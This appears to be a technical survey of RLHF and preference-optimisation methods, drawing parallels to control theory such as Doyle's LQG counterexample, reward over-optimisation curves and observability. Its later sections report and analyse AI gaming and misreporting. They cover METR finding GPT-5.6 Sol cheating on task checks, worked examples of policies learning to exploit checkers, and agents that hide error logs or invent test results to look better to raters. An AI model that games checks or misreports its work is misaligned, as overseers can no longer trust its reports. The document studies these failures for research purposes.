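- **Helpful and harmless replies.** Choosing token by token brought little improvement. Choosing by blocks improved the replies considerably and clearly beat PPO and IPO, but didn't match best-of-$K$.
- **Summaries.** Blockwise CD-Q beat IPO but again fell short of best-of-$K$.

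The quality of the value function probably explains much of the difference. Helpfulness is harder to predict from a partial answer than length is. Given two finished replies, the scorer identified the one people preferred 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that had supplied its training scores.

A separate value function has practical advantages. The same one worked on two larger PaLM 2 models without retraining, and Mudgal and colleagues could add a length penalty while the system was running. It also combined well with DPO. At a total divergence of about 5 nats, a DPO model with 8 candidates per block matched the original model with 32. But the system has to generate those candidates for every answer, whereas PPO and DPO require extra computation only during training.

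### Q-learning that starts from a language model

Q-learning is harder to apply to a pretrained model than policy gradients are. *Q-SFT* (2024) explains that learning values is very different from predicting the next token, so developers usually have to add new output layers with untrained weights. A policy gradient method can start from the pretrained model as it is.

Brown and colleagues get around part of this problem with the formula that connects advantages and probabilities in KL control. Their algorithm, KLQ, defines the Q-function as

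$$Q_\theta(s,a) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + V_\theta(s)$$

The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the first term is initially zero. Only the state value needs a new output layer. The current policy generates answers, and KLQ uses least squares to fit $Q_\theta$ to the rewards that follow. Because the policy is part of the Q-function, this fit also changes the policy, so KLQ needs no separate policy update.

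Like PPO, KLQ learns from a mixture of the critic's estimates and the later rewards. One-step Q-learning would be impractical here. If it kept its values in a table and updated them in the order the tokens were written, each pass through an answer would extend the effect of the final score back by only one token, so a 50-token answer would need 50 passes.

Intermediate rewards would also help. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) uses them in a route-finding task, where a Q-learner that also uses the model's logits as Q-values is penalised as soon as it moves between two unconnected points.

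Brown and colleagues prove that if every fit is exact, KLQ produces the same sequence of policies as a modified PPO that replaces clipping with a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. The strength of that penalty depends on how gradually KLQ updates its targets, and it is zero at the setting used in their experiments. So the theorem connects the two families of methods but doesn't show that KLQ, as tested, has PPO's protection against large updates.

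Billion-parameter models trained with KLQ or PPO on Reddit summaries and dialogue earned similar rewards at similar KL divergences, although the settings had originally been tuned for PPO. GPT-4o mini chose KLQ's answers more often than PPO's at every KL coefficient tested, but each comparison used only 32 prompts, and the confidence intervals were wide even at the 80% level.

An early test of $\lambda$ suggested that KLQ benefits from its value estimates, but Ahmadian and colleagues found the opposite for PPO. The experiments differ in algorithm and model size, so they don't show whether a critic helps on single answers.

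### Tools, conversations and unknown dynamics

The one-step view assumes that nothing unpredictable happens before the answer ends. When an agent searches the web or runs code, the dynamics are uncertain again, and DPO's derivation no longer holds because the values of the intermediate states don't cancel. After a tool responds, the value of the new state may be higher or lower than expected, and the difference remains in the sum.

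Suppose a model can either answer directly for a reward of 1 or call a tool, which yields a reward of 4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Both options average a reward of 1, so if the reference model picks each half the time, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ does the same. But under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters prefer a successful tool call to the direct answer 95% of the time and a failed one 27% of the time, which averages to 44%. DPO would therefore reduce tool use to 44%. Rafailov and colleagues suggested in 2024 that DPO on complete trajectories could teach agents to explore optimally, but their proof assumes that the next state is always the old text plus the chosen token.

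Policy gradients handle random tools more easily because the transition probabilities drop out of the gradient. *CriticSearch* (2025), a method for training search agents, applies this by training only on the tokens the model wrote, not on the search engine's text. In the example, RLOO gives the right average. If one answer uses the tool and the other doesn't, the tool's advantage is 3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, which averages to zero.

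GRPO's division by the standard deviation reintroduces a bias. In the same pair of answers, the tool's advantage becomes 1 after a success and −1 after a failure, for an average of −0.5. A lucky success increases the spread of the rewards, so dividing by that spread reduces the success's weight. The bias is smaller in larger groups.

Long tasks also make it harder to assign credit. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) extends GRPO to tasks with several steps by giving each step the total reward for the episode. This requires no critic, but a useful search early in a failed task gets the same reward as the mistake that caused the failure. CriticSearch instead uses a critic to evaluate individual steps after seeing the finished episode.

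Learning from human feedback on conversations poses the same problem. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argue that methods built around single replies are limited when reaching a goal takes planning. For example, a clarifying question may look less helpful than an immediate answer but lead to a better result. Shani and colleagues therefore collect preferences between complete conversations, so the algorithm has to estimate how each reply affected the preference.

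*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) proposes Q-functions for this purpose, but its experiments cover only single replies. *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* also objects to DPO's one-step view, and adds that human preferences can be circular, which a single score per answer cannot represent.

Other researchers have adapted DPO to several turns. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of this work, reports that multi-turn preference training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 77.5% to 83.9%. This compares the model before and after training, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from treating the problem as sequential.

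*Stability of Preference Alignment for Multi-Turn Control with LLM Policies*, a 2025 workshop paper, compares the methods on control tasks. Language models had to move through a grid described in text and share control of a racing car. DPO and a related method, CPO, risked making the policy worse when the data lacked valid examples of bad behaviour. They also struggled to recover the pretrained model's different ways of solving a task. Adding a term to GRPO that made the model imitate recorded behaviour improved its robustness in some but not all of the multi-turn settings. Both tasks are much simpler than operating a computer or a robot, so the results are better evidence of how these methods can fail than of how often they fail in practice.

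Repeated training creates another feedback loop, even for single answers. Developers often use the trained model both to write the next set of answers for comparison and as the new reference model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that, under some settings, this loop can make the model oscillate indefinitely or lose almost all variety in its answers. It also identifies settings that guarantee stability and extends the analysis to DPO.

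The three-answer example shows how the variety disappears. If each round reaches the optimum at $\beta = 1$ and its policy becomes the reference for the next round, the rewards add up, and two rounds give the same policy as one round at $\beta = 0.5$. The probability of answer C rises from 10% to 37% and then to 71%. After ten rounds it reaches 99.99%, although no single round moved the policy far from its reference.

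## When the model of the goal is wrong: Doyle's 1978 counterexample and reward over-optimisation

An optimal policy is only optimal for the model used to compute it. If the model is slightly wrong, the policy may still work almost as well, or it may fail completely. Control engineers learned in the 1970s that even a very small error in the dynamics can cause such a failure. In RLHF the error is in the reward model instead, and optimising against that model eventually makes the answers worse.

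### Stability margins

A stability margin is the amount by which the real system may differ from the design model before the controlled system becomes unstable. Engineers mainly use two, the gain margin and the phase margin. The gain margin is the range of $m$ for which the system stays stable when the control acts $m$ times as strongly as the model assumes. The phase margin is the extra lag that the loop tolerates at the frequency where a signal returns from one trip around the loop at its original size. Lag matters because a controller that reacts late to an oscillation can push at the wrong moment and amplify it. Engineers express the phase margin as an angle, so 60° is a sixth of a cycle.

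LQR has generous stability margins when the controller acts continuously. It stays stable when its gain is multiplied by any $m$ above one half, and its phase margin is at least 60°. A system with one state variable shows where the one half comes from. Let the state $x$ change at the rate $ax + u$, and let the cost be $qx^2 + u^2$, with $a > 0$ and $q > 0$. The Riccati equation gives the control $u = -kx$ with $k = a + \sqrt{a^2 + q}$. The system is stable if $mk > a$, which holds for every $m \ge \frac{1}{2}$ because $k > 2a$.

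A controller that acts only once per period tolerates less error in the strength of its control than one that acts continuously. The regulator $x' = x + u$ with $u = -0.618x$ becomes unstable if the control is more than 3.24 times as strong as expected.

### Doyle's counterexample

These guarantees require a controller that observes the whole state. In the LQG problem, the controller receives only noisy, incomplete measurements, so engineers add a Kalman filter. The filter runs a copy of the model, compares the predicted measurement with the actual one, and corrects its state estimate in proportion to the difference. Applying the LQR gain to this estimate is optimal if the model is right.

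Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, examined whether this combination has guaranteed margins too. His abstract reads, in full, "There are none." His example has two state variables, which change at the rates

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + u + w$$

The controller measures only $x_1$, with noise of intensity 1. The disturbance $w$ has intensity $\sigma$, and the cost is $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$. The optimal control is $u = -k(\hat x_1 + \hat x_2)$, where the hats mark the filter's estimates. The filter corrects both estimates by $g$ times the measurement error. The two gains are

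$$k = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}, \qquad g = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}$$

Now let the real system receive $mu$ while the filter still assumes $u$. Whether the loop is stable depends on a polynomial of degree four, all of whose coefficients must be positive. Two of them contain $m$, and they require

$$1 - \frac{k+g-4}{2kg} < m < 1 + \frac{1}{kg}$$

With $q = \sigma = 1$, both gains are 4.24 and the upper limit is 1.06, so an actuator 6% stronger than expected destabilises the optimal controller. The full stability test raises the lower limit to 0.92. With $q = \sigma = 9{,}600$, both gains are 100 and an actuator only 0.01% stronger than expected destabilises the controller. No choice of $q$ and $\sigma$ helps much, because the upper limit rises only to 1.0625 as both approach zero.

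At the upper limit of the gain for $q = \sigma = 1$, the system can rest far from its target, at $x_1 = 18.9$ and $x_2 = -18.9$. The filter estimates 17.9 and −22.2, and the controller applies $u = 17.9$. The measurement constantly differs from the filter's prediction by 1, but the filter's model does not include a stronger actuator as a possible cause. If the gain rises any further, the state drifts away.

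### How control engineers responded

Doyle suggested designing the filter for fictitious noise. The table shows the effect on his system with $q = 1$. In the last three rows, the designer assumes that the disturbance enters only together with the control.

| Design | Gains tolerated |
|---|---|
| LQR, both states measured | 0.47 and above |
| LQG, Doyle's disturbance, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.92 to 1.06 |
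| LQG, disturbance at the control, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.91 to 1.08 |
| LQG, disturbance at the control, $\sigma = 10^6$ | 0.52 to 6.05 |
| LQG, disturbance at the control, $\sigma = 10^{12}$ | 0.47 to 167 |

A filter designed for huge disturbances at the control input relies less on the predicted effect of $u$ and more on the measurements. This recovers almost the whole LQR margin, but the filter is no longer optimal for the real noise. The engineer has to exaggerate noise that enters at the control input, because raising $\sigma$ for Doyle's original disturbance makes the margin smaller.

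Robust control, which became a field of its own in the 1980s, accounts for model error in the design of the controller. The engineer describes a set of possible systems and picks the controller with the best worst-case performance over that set. For example, consider the regulator $x' = x + mu$ with cost $x^2 + u^2$, where $m$ may lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The usual gain of 0.618 has a cost coefficient of 1.62 if $m = 1$ and 2.64 in the worst case, $m = 0.5$. A gain of 0.78 lowers the worst case to 2.56 but raises the cost coefficient at $m = 1$ to 1.69.

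The best-known method, H-infinity control, limits how much the loop can amplify a signal at any frequency. If the loop multiplies the signals that pass through the uncertain part by at most four, it remains stable for every stable model error that multiplies them by less than a quarter.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy optimises an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used its scores to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on these labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

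A policy with 1.2 billion parameters was then optimised against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 described a tornado and had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 was about potholes and scored well on both. Results for single prompts vary a lot, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

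Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold score, measured from its initial value, is approximately

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and the method. The slope of the first curve is $a - b\ln d - b$, which is zero at

$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}$$

and the gold score there is $b\,d^*$. The slope of the second is $a - 2bd$, so its peak is at $d^* = a/(2b)$, with a score of $a^2/(4b)$.

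With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at 1.8 at 20 nats and falls to zero by 148 nats. If a better proxy lowers $b$ by a sixth, the peak moves to 55 nats. For best-of-$n$ with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the gain peaks at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 answers per prompt.

Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-$n$ formula when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain, because it can't hold near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

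Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly learned anything. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller policy because it started from better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Adding a KL penalty didn't raise the gold score at any given divergence. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, as ending training early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. The result fits the closed-form optimum, where $\beta$ determines how far the policy moves and the reward model determines the direction.

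Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent normal noise with the same variance as the gold score, selecting for a high proxy score would select equally for quality and for noise. Half of every gain in the proxy score would then be real, and the gold score would never decline.

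DPO has no separate reward model, but it is still prone to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

### How far the comparison with Doyle holds

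Doyle's controller and an over-optimised language model both fail because each was optimised hard against an imperfect model. In Doyle's example, larger values of $q$ and $\sigma$ raise the two gains, which shrinks the tolerated excess, $1/(kg)$. In RLHF, a policy that diverges further gives answers on which the reward model is less reliable.

Hard optimisation can improve one margin while reducing another. If Doyle's controller could measure both states, raising $q$ from 1 to 1,000 would improve the smallest tolerated gain from 0.47 to 0.06, but it would also cut the tolerated delay from 0.27 to 0.045 time units. An engineer therefore has to know which errors to expect before deciding how aggressive to make a controller.

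The main difference is where the error lies. Doyle's cost function is correct but his model of the dynamics is slightly wrong, so the failure shows up in the quantities that the controller measures and penalises. In Gao and colleagues' experiment the dynamics are exact and the objective is wrong, so the score that training maximises keeps rising and only an independent measure of quality reveals the decline. This decline is gradual, whereas Doyle's system has a sharp boundary between stable and unstable. It can also occur without a feedback loop, since best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the policy's parameters unchanged.

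This limits how far the methods of robust control can be applied to RLHF. An engineer can test an actuator and find that its gain is within 5% of the specification, but developers have no similar bound on a reward model's error for answers that nobody has compared.

### How much optimisation the data support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of $N$ draws lies about $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ standard deviations above the mean, and selecting it has a divergence of about $\ln N$, so a divergence of $K$ nats can gain at most $\sqrt{2K}$. The data set a second limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and, in this model, contain no information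 about any others. If a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, then

$$\text{gain} \le \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

in standard deviations. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, the limits are equal at 8.7 nats, and moving further from the reference model can't raise the bound. Ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more nats.

To test the effect of $M$, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score from best-of-$N$, with $N$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the results for this proxy don't establish the exact form. For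 the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fit better when the labels had no noise. Under either form, the benefit of extra comparisons diminishes quickly. The study didn't use human raters or train a policy, and its largest divergence was about 8 nats.

Their model also helps explain why the gold score can fall. If the proxy's score for every answer equals the average true reward given the data, the policy's expected proxy score equals its expected true reward, and more optimisation can't lower the true reward on average. A decline therefore requires a proxy that is too confident about some answers, and several of the proposed remedies lower the scores of answers for which the data provide little evidence.

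### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Extreme rewards are very rare under a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine reward models that sometimes make enormous errors. They write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above $t$ falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $t$, as $1/t^3$ does.

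Suppose a policy raises the probability of answers with errors above $t$ to $10/t$ and leaves the proportions among all other answers unchanged. The answers with errors above $t$ then add at least 10 to the policy's average score. The table shows the divergence this requires for two kinds of tail.

| Threshold $t$ | New probability | KL if the tail is $1/t^3$ | KL if the tail is $e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
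| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy gets the same gain with almost no divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that the score can grow without limit while the divergence approaches zero. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference model has almost the same average quality, despite its higher score. A feedback controller that keeps the divergence at a setpoint, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used, would not prevent this.

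The theorem assumes that each token leads to one known text and that the reward depends only on the finished text, which is true for single answers. The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them, and they cannot exist if the reward has an upper limit.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose that quality is normally distributed and the proxy's errors are large only for answers with a quality between −1 and 1. Even if these errors average zero, almost all of the highest scores go to mediocre answers.

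Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models by scoring 30,000 random token sequences with each. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. A search for inputs with extreme scores found nothing dangerous, since a policy that used the highest-scoring input 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward for a divergence of 13 nats. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed therefore probably comes from errors that depend on quality, not from heavy tails. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues obtained a good fit with a theory based on normally distributed rewards. This supports the same conclusion, but only for answers common enough to appear among 8,192 samples.

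### Ensembles

If several reward models make different mistakes, their disagreement shows where they are unreliable. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. In this invented example, one of the models badly overrates answer B:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus half the variance |
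|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

B ranks above A by the mean but below it under the two cautious rules. Using the lowest score applies the worst-case rule of robust control to a set of five reward models.

The experiment copied the gold-model design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. Some runs reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. With best-of-$n$ sampling, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% without label noise and up to 75% with it. The cautious rules showed no over-optimisation up to $n = 12{,}500$. With PPO, these rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

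*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in a reward, but don't eliminate it, because all the members sometimes make the same mistake. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than ensembles like Coste's, whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Separate pretraining takes a lot of computation, and much of the later work has tried to reduce the computation ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists versions that share one network with several output layers, or average the parameters of several reward models into one. Sharing a network saves computation but also gives the members more errors in common.

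### Constraints

Another remedy is to stop maximising the reward model's score once it reaches the level where true quality peaks. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes such a method, which Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023. Developers first train without a KL penalty and record the reward model's score at the point where the gold score is highest. They then train a policy to reach that score while staying as close as possible to the reference model. Finding the peak requires a trustworthy measure of quality.

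Constraints can also separate goals that a single score would combine. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) maximises a safety score subject to a minimum helpfulness score of −0.647. In an experiment with two candidate replies per prompt, the reference policy fell short of this minimum by 0.239. After training, the shortfall was 0.0006 on the training data and zero on the test data, and the safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. Learned reward models supplied all of these scores, so the experiment shows that the method meets its constraint but not that the replies are safer.

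Such methods usually give each constraint a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls while the policy satisfies it with a margin. This is integral control, as in the loop that adjusted $\beta$, and it can oscillate. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the guarantees for this approach hold only on average over the policies produced during training. If the policy alternates between violating the constraint by 0.2 and satisfying it by a margin of 0.2, the constraint is met on average but the final model may violate it, and developers can't average the parameters of large models. The paper proposes a fixed penalty that applies only while the policy violates the constraint. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the multipliers but changes the updates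 so that the last policy converges.

### Pessimism

Pessimistic training uses the lowest reward that is still plausible given the data. Suppose one answer has an estimated reward of 1.0, give or take 0.1, and another has 1.5, give or take 0.8. The plain estimates favour the second answer, but the pessimistic values are 0.9 and 0.7, so the policy learns to prefer the first.

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) formulates this as a game in which the policy maximises its reward under an adversarially chosen reward model. As in robust control, the guarantee covers the worst case within a set. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains the reward model to be pessimistic, and warns that too much pessimism excludes good policies. In the example, halving both margins of error would change the values to 0.95 and 1.1 and reverse the choice. The method therefore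 depends on how well developers can estimate the uncertainty.

One way to estimate it is to measure how unusual an answer is. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compares the reward model's internal features for an answer with their usual range in answers from before reinforcement learning, and penalises deviations in directions where there is little evidence. If a feature normally varies by 1, an answer that deviates by 5 gets five times the penalty of one that deviates by 1. Unlike a KL penalty, this method does not penalise a rare answer if its features are ordinary.

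Developers can also reduce the uncertainty by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. If $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, cover equal parts of the distance $d$, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gold score of $b\,d \ln k$. With the earlier values of $a = 1$, $b = 0.4$ and $d = 4.5$, four rounds would reach a gold score of 4.3, compared with 1.8 for one round. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round.

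### Reward hacking in trained models

The gold-model experiments used small models that couldn't deliberately manipulate their reward. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for models that can. Current models work as agents on long programming tasks, where a program checks the result, and some exploit loopholes in the check.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, encountered this in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, meaning how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. According to eWEEK's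 *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range where METR considers its test reliable. OpenAI also acknowledges in its system card that the model sometimes cheated on tasks, according to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, so the score is weak evidence of the model's abilities unless somebody inspects how the model earned it. The evaluation doesn't show why the model cheats. Training on flawed checks is one possible cause, but confirming that would require comparing the model before and after that training.

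The closed-form optimum does show how training could have this effect, even with a KL penalty and a reward that can't exceed 1. Suppose that on a hard task the reference model finds an honest solution 0.1% of the time and a way to cheat 1% of the time, and that the checker gives both a reward of 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy cheats 91% of the time, because the penalty preserves the relative probabilities of answers with equal rewards.

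If the checker had a 90% chance of catching each attempt to cheat, the average reward for cheating would fall to 0.1, and the optimal policy would cheat 0.1% of the time. But if the checker always caught 90% of cheating methods and always missed the rest, the policy would switch to the missed methods and cheat 49% of the time.

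## What human raters cannot observe

A checker that always misses certain ways of cheating rewards them as if they were honest work. Human raters make the same mistake when they can't see part of what a model did or don't have time to examine it. Control engineers face a similar problem when their sensors measure only part of a system's state, and they have an exact test for whether the measurements are enough to work out the rest.

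### Observability

A system is observable if its measurements and known inputs determine its state. Kalman introduced the concept in 1960 in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*. One of his examples of a system with measurable outputs was a car. A speedometer measures its speed, and an onlooker can judge its position by eye.

Suppose that the car drives along a straight road at a constant velocity. Its state consists of its position $p$ in metres and its velocity $v$ in metres per second, and every second

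$$\begin{pmatrix} p' \\ v' \end{pmatrix} = A \begin{pmatrix} p \\ v \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

An onlooker who sees the car at 10 metres, and at 13 metres one second later, can work out that its velocity is 3 metres per second. A passenger who sees only the speedometer reads the same velocity every second and cannot tell whether the car started at 10 metres or at 500.

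The rank test turns this into a calculation. Let $C$ be the row that picks out the measured quantity. The first measurement is $C$ times the initial state, the next is $CA$ times the initial state, and so on. For a state with $n$ variables, the engineer stacks the rows $C, CA, \ldots, CA^{n-1}$ and counts how many are independent. The system is observable if and only if this number, the rank, is $n$. For the car, $n$ is 2:

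$$\text{position: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \text{ rank } 2 \qquad\qquad \text{velocity: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \text{ rank } 1$$

Each further speedometer reading adds another copy of the same row. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese show in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* that if $n$ successive measurements of a linear system with $n$ state variables can't separate two states, further measurements can't either. Known inputs don't help, because the engineer can already calculate their effect. A different kind of measurement does help. One look at a kilometre marker is enough to work out the car's position throughout the trip, since the speedometer readings give the distance travelled before and after.

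The timing of measurements can matter too. In an example from Dahleh and colleagues' notes, an engineer measures the position of an oscillating particle. If the measurements are exactly half an oscillation apart, each position is the negative of the previous one, whatever the velocity, so the engineer cannot determine the velocity.

Doyle's LQG example has the same matrices as the car with position measurements, so it passes the observability test. His controller got enough information from the measurements but failed because its model was slightly wrong, whereas raters can lack the information they need.

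### Comparing behaviours that look the same

Suppose a programming assistant reports that all tests passed. In one case it ran the tests, and in another it invented the result, but the rater sees the same report. The rater therefore picks each answer half the time when choosing between the two, and both win equally often against any third answer. The Bradley–Terry scores that fit these choices are equal, and collecting more comparisons would not separate them.

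If invented and real results earn equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's ratio of invented to real results. If some honest reports admit that a test failed, raters may prefer invented reports that show no failures, and training then raises this ratio.

A reward model could still score the two behaviours differently if its input included the commands the assistant ran. It might have learned from other cases, where raters noticed an invented result, that reporting a test without running it is bad. But this depends on how the network generalises, and comparisons of the two identical reports cannot confirm or correct that generalisation.

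### A rater who guesses what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees only an observation of each trajectory, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. Let $G(\tau)$ be the true total reward of trajectory $\tau$, let $o(\tau)$ be what the rater sees of it, and let $B(\tau' \mid o)$ be the probability that the rater gives to trajectory $\tau'$ after seeing $o$. The rater compares observations using the Bradley–Terry formula and the average reward under this belief. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so with unlimited data it learns the apparent reward

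$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid o(\tau))\, G(\tau')$$

For some trajectories the apparent reward is too high and for others too low. Let $E^+$ be a policy's average overestimation and $E^-$ its average underestimation. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G_{\text{obs}}] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G] + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with the optimal policy under the true reward. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better than the optimal policy and has a higher $E^+$. It shows overjustification if it has a lower true reward than the optimal policy and a lower $E^-$. They illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting documenting last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

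They prove that whenever RLHF prefers a suboptimal policy to an optimal one, at least one of these failures must occur. The preferred policy has a higher apparent reward but a lower true reward, so by the equation its $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger, which requires a higher $E^+$ or a lower $E^-$. The proof doesn't assume that the model intends to deceive. It also covers DPO, which is fitted to the same comparisons.

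In one of their examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. Installing the driver earns a reward of 1. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, a failed one subtracts 5, and hiding a failure subtracts another 1. The rater reads only the log. If the agent suppresses error messages, a failed installation leaves the same log as no attempt. The table gives the average rewards in two situations.

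| Behaviour | True reward, CUDA succeeds 50% of the time | Apparent reward, 50% suspicion | True reward, CUDA succeeds 10% of the time | Apparent reward, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

"Suspicion" is the probability that the rater assigns to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA. At 50% suspicion, the rater values such a log at −2, the average of 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. A logged failure is worth −4. Hiding errors therefore looks better to the rater than logging them until suspicion exceeds 83%, even though hiding them is actually worse.

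More suspicion can cause overjustification instead. When CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the driver. But a rater with 90% suspicion values the log from stopping so little that training favours attempting CUDA with full logging, even though it will probably fail. If the chance of success is below one third but not zero, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the best policy. Attempting CUDA with errors hidden always looks better to the rater than stopping, because a failure produces the same log as stopping and a success is visible.

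A perfectly rational rater who knew how often the policy hides failures would judge it correctly on average. Real raters don't know this, and how suspicious they should be changes as training changes the policy.

### Recovering the true reward

A learner might do better if it knew the rater's beliefs and corrected for them. Lang and colleagues show when this works, and the condition resembles the rank test. Two reward functions fit all comparisons equally well if their average difference under the rater's belief is the same for every possible observation. If this holds only for reward functions that differ by a constant, the comparisons determine the true total reward up to a constant, which doesn't affect the choice of policy.

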